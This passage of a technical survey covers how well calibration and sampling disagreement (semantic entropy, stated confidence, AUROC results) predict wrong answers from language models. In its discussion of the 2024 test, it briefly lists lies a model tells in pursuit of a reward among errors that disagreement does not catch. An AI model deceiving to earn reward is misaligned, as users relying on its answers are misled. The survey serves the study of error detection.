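Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for why the confidence of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, would match its accuracy. Training adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that followed. If the model's confidence didn't match its accuracy, a simple adjustment would reduce this loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training has probably already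 made any such adjustment.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Leaving aside the choice of wording and the choice among the other answers, the average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

If the model lowered the top answer's probability to 0.6 and raised the others in proportion, the loss would be

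−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats

The model would save 0.023 nats per question without learning a single new fact.

The general adjustment depends on c, the probability of the top answer. It multiplies the probability of every text with that meaning by e^τ(c), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44. For questions with the same c, the rate at which the loss changes as τ moves away from 0 is

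c − (share of those questions on which the top answer is right)

Here the rate is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so lowering τ reduces the loss. The rate is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. Because the loss is convex in τ, no adjustment of any size can reduce it at that point.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The proof covers any model, any set of questions and any rule for grouping answers. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments would lower its loss only slightly.

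Kalai and colleagues use a simpler version of the idea. They take every text whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, multiply that probability by a factor s, and show that the loss changes with s at a rate equal to the model's miscalibration at that threshold. Their result doesn't deal with the meanings of texts, and testing calibration at a single threshold is weaker than testing it at every level of confidence.

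A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues prove that calibrated base models must make errors on arbitrary facts that rarely appear in training data. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. But a calibrated model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday should spread its answers over the calendar, so disagreement among a few samples would reveal its ignorance.

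### What remains conjecture

Calibration is equivalent to the lack of easy improvements, so a real model is calibrated only if training has already made those improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training a base model makes nearly every adjustment the model could easily learn. They cite a proof of a weaker result, that minimising the loss over a family of networks removes any gain that somewhat smaller networks could represent, but real training isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum.

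Nakkiran and colleagues also conjecture that the adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict, as it writes, how likely each final answer is. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make KRAS G12C a less likely answer it may have to change the probabilities of the first words of a sentence. To do this, it must already be able to predict how likely the sentence is to end in G12C. They prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it has access to such predictions at every point in the answer, but they don't prove that training will find the circuit.

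The model needs to predict only what it will answer, which is much easier than knowing whether the answer is right. The theory's main testable claim is therefore that a base model should be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. It should usually be able to do this for short factual answers. It often won't be able to when it writes out its reasoning first (chain of thought), because it can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn rewards rather than to predict text.

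### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer briefly, in a sentence or, for mathematics, with a chain of thought. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right.

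Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence. Calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy, so a weak base model can be as well calibrated as a strong one if its answers vary more.

Chain of thought made base models underconfident in mathematics, meaning the top answer was right more often than its share of the samples suggested. On grade-school problems, it was nearly always right even when it had only a weak plurality. A system that used this share as a probability would abstain too often, so it would withhold correct answers but wouldn't give wrong ones with high confidence.

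To test the proposed cause, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen models to predict each model's eventual answer without any reasoning. Where the add-on could reproduce the distribution of answers, the original model tended to be well calibrated. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison has only 15 points, from five model sizes and three answer styles. The poor predictions all came from the chain-of-thought cases and one very small model, so the correlation may reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering directly.

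Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score can separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model's top answer has a 60% share of the samples on every question and is right on 60% of the questions, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the share doesn't help decide when to abstain. Lamb and colleagues distinguish the two properties for this reason, and criticise earlier research for focusing only on separation.

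### What post-training changes

Many of the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident, so their sampled answers agreed more often than they were right. A comparison of three related Mistral models suggests that the training objective matters. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, was much less so. Imitation minimises the same kind of loss as the original training, but learning from preferences does not. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the pattern matches what the theory predicts.

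Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They gave multiple-choice questions to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with and without the markers that label user and assistant turns. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, using the probabilities of the answer letters, which repeated sampling at temperature 1 would estimate.

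The average error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 after instruction tuning and 0.22 with the chat format added, so most of the increase came from instruction tuning. The increase varied widely between models. With the chat format, the error rose from about 0.06 to 0.11 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and from about 0.06 to 0.42 for a Gemma model with 4 billion.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the usual way to train reasoning models, seems to have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models' confidence rises and their overconfidence worsens during this training. Training with rewards doesn't have to cause this. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for right answers that agree with the other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them, so the training explicitly aims to link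 agreement with correctness.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two usually differ in other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the parameters. The models are post-trained in both modes, so the experiment complements the tests on base models.

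Althoubi drew eight answers per question and calculated the chance that two different wrong samples give the same answer:

C = ∑ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If five wrong samples split 4–1, C = 0.6, and if all five differ, C = 0.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model's C rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of distinct answers it produced fell from 522 to 339. Reasoning also left fewer questions with errors, and the remaining ones might have been unusual, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that each mode got wrong at least twice. C still rose in all nine cases with enough data, by a median of 0.12.

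Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Fewer questions produce errors, but an error is more likely to be repeated when it occurs. The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong could therefore go up or down, and C alone isn't enough to tell which.

### When there is one right answer

Calibration concerns averages over many questions. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove what a model's entropy implies about the probability it gives to the truth. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers, p, is from the true one, p*:

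KL(p* ‖ p) = ∑ p*(y) ln (p*(y) / p(y)), over the answers y

If only one answer is right, this reduces to −ln p(truth), which is 0.22 nats if the model gives the truth a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 nats if the model gives it 0.2.

Their first theorem is that high entropy limits the probability of the truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.5 nats. A split of 0.8 and 0.2 has almost exactly this entropy:

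−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

Neither answer can have a probability above about 0.8, because a more uneven split would have less entropy. This limit applies to the right answer too, so the epistemic uncertainty must be at least 0.22 nats.

The theorem holds for any model, but its limit is loose. The correct answer may still have a probability of 0.8, in which case the top answer is right. The limit also rises with the number of possible answers. With ten possible answers and an entropy of 0.5 nats, the correct answer can have a probability of up to 0.91, because the remaining probability can be spread over the other nine. High entropy rules out near-certainty about the correct answer, but it doesn't show that the most common answer is wrong.

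Low entropy does not guarantee that the top answer is right. If the entropy is at most 0.5 nats, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.8, but it may be wrong, and then the right answer has a probability of at most 0.2. When a question has only one right answer, the loss is −ln p(right answer), so each such error adds at least 1.61 nats to the total loss. Tomov and colleagues' second theorem uses the average loss to limit how often these errors can happen.

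Take 100 questions with an average loss of 0.2 nats, or 20 nats in total. That total allows for at most 12 low-entropy errors, since 13 would cost almost 21 nats. If 80 of the questions have low entropy, the top answer must be right on at least 68 of them, or 85%. In general, if L is the average loss and q the share of questions with low entropy,

P(top answer is right, given low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / (1.61q)

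The guarantee weakens if the model is seldom confident. With the same average loss but only 20 low-entropy questions, the theorem still allows 12 errors, so as few as 8 answers might be right. The proof by Tomov and colleagues contains a stricter bound, which they left out of the theorem for simplicity. Each of the other 80 questions has high entropy and adds at least 0.22 nats of loss, for a total of nearly 18 nats. That leaves only about 2 nats for the low-entropy questions, enough for one error, so at least 19 of the 20 answers are right.

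Near-unanimous errors add even more to the loss. If the top answer has a probability of at least 0.99 and is wrong, the loss is at least 4.6 nats, so a total of 20 nats allows at most four such errors. This is a good reason to expect agreement to indicate truth in a model with low average loss, but the theorem doesn't show that a particular model has a low loss. To find out, a developer needs questions with known answers, and could use them to count the confident errors directly. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why agreement can indicate truth than for verifying that it does in a particular model.

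### When there are several right answers

Entropy is not a reliable measure of ignorance when a question may have more than one right answer. Suppose a model gives sotorasib and adagrasib a probability of 0.5 each. If the question was to name a drug that blocks KRAS G12C, and the two are equally likely as right answers, then p* = p and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If the question was which such drug US regulators approved first, only sotorasib is right and the epistemic uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so entropy, top-answer share and every other function of that distribution cannot distinguish them.

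Tomov and colleagues' third result, a proposition, extends this to any distribution a model gives over K possible answers. The epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the true distribution matches the model's, but at least ln K if only the model's least likely answer is right, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. In their tests on questions with several right answers, the usual scores ranked the questions by epistemic uncertainty only a little better than chance.

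The proof assumes that the score depends only on the model's distribution of answers. It doesn't rule out a method that also uses the question's wording to detect that the question asks for one example out of many. Tomov and colleagues point out that the difficulty comes from not knowing how much ambiguity there is, rather than from ambiguity itself. If we knew that all K answers were equally good, we could calculate the epistemic uncertainty exactly.

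Under their definition, a model can also have high epistemic uncertainty even if its answers are always correct. One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. They estimate p* from how often Wikipedia states each fact, which gives heat 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. A model that always answered "heat" would never be wrong. But their calculations assign a probability of 0.01 to each answer a model never gives, so its epistemic uncertainty would be about 1.9 nats. A model would get about the same score on a question with only one right answer if it gave that answer a probability of just 0.15.

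Abstention should depend on whether an answer is right, so the model doesn't need to match Wikipedia's frequencies. The impossibility result still applies when sampled answers vary widely, since an even split between sotorasib and adagrasib may mean that both answers are right or that one is wrong. The result is less damaging when the answers vary little. If a model always gives the same answer, that answer only has to be one of the acceptable ones, and having more acceptable answers can only improve its chances of being right.

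Asking several different models doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues exclude such ensembles from their clustering objection because ensembles measure disagreement between models rather than within one. But if three models are asked for one component of the fire triangle and each always names a different one, they disagree as much as possible even though all three are right. Tomov and colleagues prove that disagreement in an ensemble can be high even when epistemic uncertainty is zero.

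### Which models meet the assumptions

The theorem about high entropy requires only that a question has one right answer. The theorem about low entropy also requires a low average loss on the questions people ask. Both theorems concern the model's true probabilities, which ten samples estimate only roughly. Neither requires a particular kind of training, but a model that has become overconfident will have a higher loss, which weakens the low-entropy guarantee.

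The explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues applies more narrowly, to models trained by cross-entropy loss, on questions similar to their training text, when the model can predict its own answers. It also requires sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities from training unchanged. At 0.2, the top answer's calibrated 60% share of samples would rise to 88%, as in the earlier sotorasib example, but that answer would still be right only 60% of the time.

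The explanation also depends on the training text being correct. If that text repeats a popular misconception, a model reduces its loss by repeating it with confidence, so agreement among its answers is least trustworthy on questions that many people get wrong in the same way. Kalai and colleagues list such copied falsehoods as a separate source of error. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

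Open-weight base models that give short answers come closest to meeting these conditions, and models fine-tuned only to imitate examples may also come close, but few people use either as an assistant. Commercial assistants are normally trained further with rewards or preferences, and many reason before they answer. Developers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, for example, so they can't use it in the short-answer setting where the theory predicts calibration.

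The theory doesn't predict whether a model that fails the conditions is calibrated, so developers have to measure it. They can do this even when a company hides token probabilities. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) takes a model's confidence in an answer to be how often that meaning appears among its samples, and reports that on five leading commercial models this worked better than asking the models how confident they were. Developers should repeat the measurement after changing a model's settings, because in Althoubi's experiment switching on reasoning changed how often wrong answers agreed.

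## Tests of how well disagreement predicts wrong answers

Researchers test whether disagreement predicts a particular model's errors on questions with known answers, because this can't be determined from theory. Most report the AUROC, the chance that an uncertainty score is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

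### The 2024 test

Farquhar and colleagues ran the best-known test on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now superseded. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary-school word problems (SVAMP). The researchers computed semantic entropy from ten answers to each question, sampled at temperature 1. GPT-4 marked a separate answer, the model's best attempt, right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

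Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Plain entropy, which counts different wordings as different answers, scored 0.691. P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer, scored 0.698, even though the prompt included the model's sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations scored 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question missing from its training data. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

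Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accuracy rises when a system refuses the most uncertain questions, and semantic entropy again did best on average. In their biography test, 45 of GPT-4's 150 claims were false, so 70% were true. Rejecting the 30 most uncertain claims could raise that to at most 87.5%, if all 30 were false. When the system rejected up to a fifth of the claims, semantic entropy gave higher accuracy than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Beyond a fifth, P(True) was slightly better.

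GPT-4 often declined to answer the follow-up questions in this test. If more than half of its responses to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program set the entropy to its maximum. Some of the method's success with GPT-4 may therefore come from detecting these phrases rather than from measuring disagreement.

Scoring against the answer key also counts errors that Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to detect, namely learned misconceptions, systematic failures of reasoning and lies that a model tells in pursuit of a reward. They therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. But a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know about every kind of error, so 0.790 itself is the relevant figure for that decision.

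They also infer that confabulations are a main kind of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could have learned to spot any kind. This is weak evidence, since the classifier was a simple regression trained on 400 questions per set and may have missed patterns that a better one would have found.

### Newer models and a simpler rival

Semantic entropy has performed about as well on newer models. On questions with one right answer, *Why Don't You Know?* reports AUROCs of 0.807 for a Llama 3.1 model, 0.804 for a Gemma 3 model and 0.767 for a Qwen 2.5 model. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) compares semantic entropy with other methods on models that answer questions about audio recordings. Semantic entropy was among the most consistent methods on tests of understanding and reasoning, but on tests of trustworthiness the ranking of methods varied from model to model.

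However, the methods competing with disagreement have become stronger. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on 9,960 trivia questions and 3,610 Google searches. They had GPT-4.1 grade each model's most likely answer, and measured disagreement by sampling eight more answers at a temperature of 0.5. One competing method was the probability the model gave to its answer, which needs no extra samples. Another was P(True), this time without showing the model any sampled answers.

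Cao and colleagues' own method combines sampling with self-assessment. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, presents one from each group as an option in a multiple-choice question, and adds "None of the above". The model's confidence in its original answer is the probability it gives to the option matching that answer. The table shows the average AUROC over the seven models.

| Score | Trivia | Google searches |
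|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.835 | 0.775 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.884 | 0.756 |
| P(True), without samples | 0.840 | 0.728 |
| Choice among grouped answers | 0.932 | 0.841 |

On trivia, the probability of a single answer predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did for all seven models. Temperature may partly explain this. Suppose a model gives one of two possible one-word answers a probability of 0.9. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to 0.99, so eight samples will all agree about 91% of the time. When they do, the entropy is 0, the same as for an answer with a probability of 0.999, even though the probabilities still show which answer is less certain. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) similarly notes that a model may repeat a wrong answer in every sample and still give its words a low probability.

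Answer length matters too. Semantic entropy's main advantage is that it ignores paraphrase, but Cao and colleagues' prompts encouraged answers of a few words, which leave little room for paraphrase. When the same models summarised news articles in a sentence, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the probability of the answer, though neither is good enough to rely on.

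Other comparisons differ on which score is better. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, covers eleven tasks and reports that scores based on token probabilities, which take little computation, often match scores that need more. But *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.884 for semantic entropy on trivia, against 0.664 for the probability of the answer, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer should therefore compare both scores on the intended model, with answers of the intended length.

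Combining samples with self-assessment helped more reliably. With only two extra samples, Cao and colleagues' method reached an average of 0.924 on trivia, while semantic entropy reached 0.862 with sixteen. Their method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, but developers who use those models can still measure disagreement or ask the model how confident it is.

### Asking the model instead

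Small models are poor at stating their confidence. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On grade-school mathematics, the model was right 65% of the time but gave an average confidence of 98.8. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, little better than guessing. On trivia, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.793 for the similarity of five sampled answers.

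Ou and colleagues found a larger gap with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On one question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.776. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.426, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. On another set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.609.

Larger models may be better at assessing their own answers. Farquhar and colleagues saw signs of this in P(True), and Cao and colleagues' results for the Qwen 2.5 family fit this pattern. On trivia questions, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.832 at 7 billion parameters to 0.890 at 32 billion, while that of semantic entropy rose only from 0.833 to 0.844. On questions from Google searches, P(True) also improved but was still slightly worse than semantic entropy at 32 billion.

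Stated confidence has a further advantage in reasoning models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They drew ten answers per question, each with a stated confidence, and calculated the results a user would get with fewer answers. They compared top-answer share, the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the top answer, and the average of these two scores. The table gives the AUROCs for all three.

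| Score | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Top-answer share, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With the same number of samples, stated confidence predicted wrong answers better on average than disagreement did in all three groups of subjects. Disagreement among eight samples beat a single stated confidence, but took roughly eight times as much computation. When only a few samples could be drawn, the best method was to draw two answers, ask for a confidence with each, and combine the disagreement and confidence scores. This beat either score alone with eight samples, and the exact weighting made little difference.

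With two samples, top-answer share can only be 0.5 or 1, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Adding the model's stated confidence separates some of these answers, which may explain why the combination helps most when there are few samples. Del and colleagues also found that the two scores rank questions more similarly as the number of samples grows, which leaves less to gain from combining them.

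Some results differ from the averages. With eight samples, top-answer share had an AUROC of 0.668 on law questions, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. On 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, top-answer share had an AUROC of 0.900 and stated confidence had 0.817, though 60 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

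Del and colleagues also ran one model, gpt-oss-20b, with more and less reasoning. For the same total amount of generated text, agreement was a much weaker signal when the model reasoned at length, while stated confidence remained a strong one. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match may explain this, because matching wrong answers look like answers the model knows.

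The advantage Farquhar and colleagues found for disagreement over asking the model has therefore held for small models but not for these reasoning models. It is less clear whether it holds for the strongest commercial models. In the semantic-sampling study of five such models, sampled answers did better than asking, but the study focused on calibration rather than on ranking right answers above wrong ones.

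### How grading can distort the results

Every AUROC depends on the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. Many researchers have produced these labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words appear in the same order in both an answer and a reference answer. Researchers commonly count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

Suppose the reference answer is "KRAS G12C". The correct sentence "Sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" has seven words and contains both reference words, but in reverse order, so only one counts as a match. It scores 0.22 and is marked wrong. The wrong answer "KRAS G12D" has one matching word out of two, so it scores 0.5 and is marked right.

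*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much this changes the results. Three people graded 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and a language model judge gave different verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the language model's agreement with the human graders was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen answers.

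Judging answers with the language model instead of ROUGE-L reduced the apparent performance of many detection methods. For a Mistral model answering Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the average probability of the answer's words, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy changed less. Its average AUROC over three question sets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for the Mistral model and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for a Llama model. Farquhar and colleagues' main result avoids the problem with ROUGE-L because they used GPT-4 to grade sentence-length answers.

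*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why bad grading can favour one uncertainty score over another. Grading mistakes unrelated to a score push its AUROC towards 0.5, which understates its performance but doesn't systematically favour any method. If the mistakes and the score both depend on the same thing, such as answer length, a poor score can look good. For example, ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and the probability of an answer falls with every added word. A long, correct answer then gets a high uncertainty and is marked wrong, which counts as a detected error even though the answer was right.

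Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven grading methods, four models and four question sets. Answer length alone competed well with real uncertainty scores when answers were graded by word overlap, but it came last when a language model graded them. Of the grading methods, language models also agreed best with people, who graded 450 of the answers.

Length may still help predict wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer even when a language model did the grading. For the Llama model, the variation in length among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.751, close to the 0.773 of semantic entropy. But variation in length is a crude measure of disagreement, and the length of a single answer had an AUROC of only 0.671, so these results are compatible with those of Santilli and colleagues.

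If a language model both grades the answers and helps compute the score, its mistakes can bias both in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group answers and GPT-4 to grade them, and two related models might make similar mistakes. If both treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, the entropy would be high and the grader would mark a correct date wrong, so the test would count a false alarm as a correct prediction. Farquhar and colleagues reduced this risk by checking GPT-4's grading against human judgement.

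*The Illusion of Progress* grades refusals to answer as hallucinations. A model that refuses in all ten samples has a semantic entropy of 0, so this rule penalises semantic entropy for missing an error even though the model made no false claim.

Wrong answers in a benchmark may also differ from right ones in style or topic, and a detector trained on labelled examples can exploit this flaw. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares any detector whose AUROC exceeds 0.85 with a classifier given only the text. If the detector's AUROC is less than 0.05 higher, the paper flags the result as a possible artefact of how the benchmark was built.

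### Easy and hard questions

The choice of questions affects the AUROC as much as the choice of score does. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that normally accompany some of their questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. This tests how well a score detects missing knowledge, but it provides less evidence of how well the score detects mistakes in reading a supplied document, a task for which many companies use language models.

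The 2024 test also included only elementary mathematics. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) collected five solutions from GPT-4o to each of 998 AIME problems and tested methods that compare one solution with the others. People checked the solutions' labels. The methods seemed good at detecting wrong solutions but poor at recognising correct ones.

Part of this contrast arises because the problems were hard for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It got only 137 of the 998 solutions fully right. Muhammed and colleagues used a measure based on precision, the share of flagged solutions that belong to the category in question. Because 86% of the solutions were flawed, flagging solutions at random would score about 0.86 for detecting flawed ones and 0.14 for detecting correct ones. Muhammed and colleagues therefore warn against reading the scores as absolute.

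Comparing whole solutions is also a problem because two solutions can share most of their steps and end in different answers, or take different routes to the same answer. Del and colleagues compared only final answers, and on their 60 AIME problems the share of samples that gave the most common answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones well.

### What a good AUROC can hide

AUROC measures how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, but a developer has to choose a cut-off and accept the wrong answers that pass it. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its main measure, as do Del and colleagues and Cao and colleagues. Readers can't work out from an AUROC alone how accurate a system would be if it answered, say, 80% of questions.

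A simple case shows how much can remain hidden. Suppose a score records only whether ten samples all agree. They agree on 84% of the questions that the model gets right and on 26% of those it gets wrong. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

½ × (1 + 0.84 − 0.26) = 0.79

which matches the result of the 2024 test. If the model is right on 700 questions out of 1,000, its samples agree on 588 right answers and 78 wrong ones. A system that answers only when they agree would answer 666 questions and get 12% of them wrong. That is much better than 30%, but no stricter cut-off exists that would remove the remaining 78 errors.

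A score with more possible values allows stricter cut-offs, but stricter cut-offs also discard more right answers. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.79, and the model is again right 70% of the time. To keep errors to 5% of its answers, the system could answer only about 155 of 1,000 questions. It would withhold about 550 right answers to avoid about 290 wrong ones.

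The result also depends on how often the model is right, because abstention can't make a system useful if the model has few right answers to keep. The model's overall accuracy doesn't affect the AUROC if the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same. Ou and colleagues report accuracy averaged over every possible share of questions answered. When their smallest model used semantic entropy to decide what to answer, this average was 47% on one question set and 8% on another.

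### Medical questions

In several tests, semantic entropy has predicted wrong answers less well on medical questions than on trivia. Researchers in this area often use medicine as an example because wrong answers can harm patients. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* compares the two kinds of question using small models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Trivia | Life sciences (BioASQ) | MedicalQA |
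|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

The Llama model was right on 64% of the trivia questions but only 22% of the MedicalQA questions, where the probability of the answer scored 0.690 and predicted wrong answers as well as semantic entropy did. Even if semantic entropy had scored 0.79 on MedicalQA, with the same rates of agreement as in the earlier example, the samples would have agreed on 185 right answers and 203 wrong ones out of 1,000 questions, so more than half of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. Larger models would probably do better, mainly because they would know more of the answers.

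Questions with short answers also leave out much of what doctors do. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) recommends semantic entropy as a safety check, citing Farquhar and colleagues, but some of the errors it describes would be hard to detect this way. In one study, GPT-4 found 80 dangerous drug combinations in real patients' medication lists, while established software found 280. GPT-4's output varied when researchers repeated a query, so sampling might have revealed some of the omissions, but an interaction that it missed every time would have caused no disagreement.

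Evidence from medical practice is limited. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of ways to detect and reduce hallucinations, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations. They differed too much in their methods and definitions of hallucination for the reviewers to combine the results.

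The BioASQ and MedicalQA results show how well a score ranks a model's answers, but not whether doctors who see the score make fewer mistakes. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 rather than a doctor graded the BioASQ answers. The effect on doctors is hard to predict from accuracy alone. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed no more accurately with a language model's help, although the model scored 90% by itself. Doctors might likewise ignore a justified warning, or check an answer less carefully because the samples agreed. Testing this would require a trial in which some doctors see the uncertainty score and others see only the answer.

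## Experiments in which agreement and truth come apart

An AUROC combines all of a model's errors into one number, so it doesn't show which errors an uncertainty score misses. Some researchers have therefore looked for cases in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty, and for cases in which its answers vary although it has the relevant knowledge. They have also tested fixes, such as comparing several models or asking the user to clarify the question.

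### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model may repeat a false answer because it never learned the true one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) rules out this explanation by using only questions that the model can answer correctly. It tests Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on trivia questions and questions from Google searches.

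They first ask the model a question six times, once with the most likely token chosen at every step and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If the model is consistently right, they treat the answer as known. They then put a short text before the question and keep the cases where the model now gets it wrong. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob faces a hard test that he only needs to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Finally, they measure how certain the model is of its wrong answer, using semantic entropy, the probability of the answer's first token, or the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens.

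Simhi and colleagues took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the cut-off between certain and uncertain that gave the fewest certain wrong answers and uncertain right answers combined. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

For the base Mistral model with the child's text, an answer counted as "certain" if its first token had a probability above 0.5, and about 20% of the wrong answers did. If the first token settles the answer and has a probability of 0.6, ten samples at temperature 1 will all agree less than 1% of the time, so many of these errors would still show some disagreement. The instruction-tuned Mistral model gave its errors higher probabilities, with about 20% of them having a first-token probability of at least 0.9. At 0.9, ten samples all agree about 35% of the time.

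Simhi and colleagues also tested how well a system could avoid these errors by abstaining. They compared abstention based on first-token probability, predictive entropy and the diversity of sampled answers. All three methods missed a substantial share of the errors, and diversity missed the most.

### Are these errors just noise?

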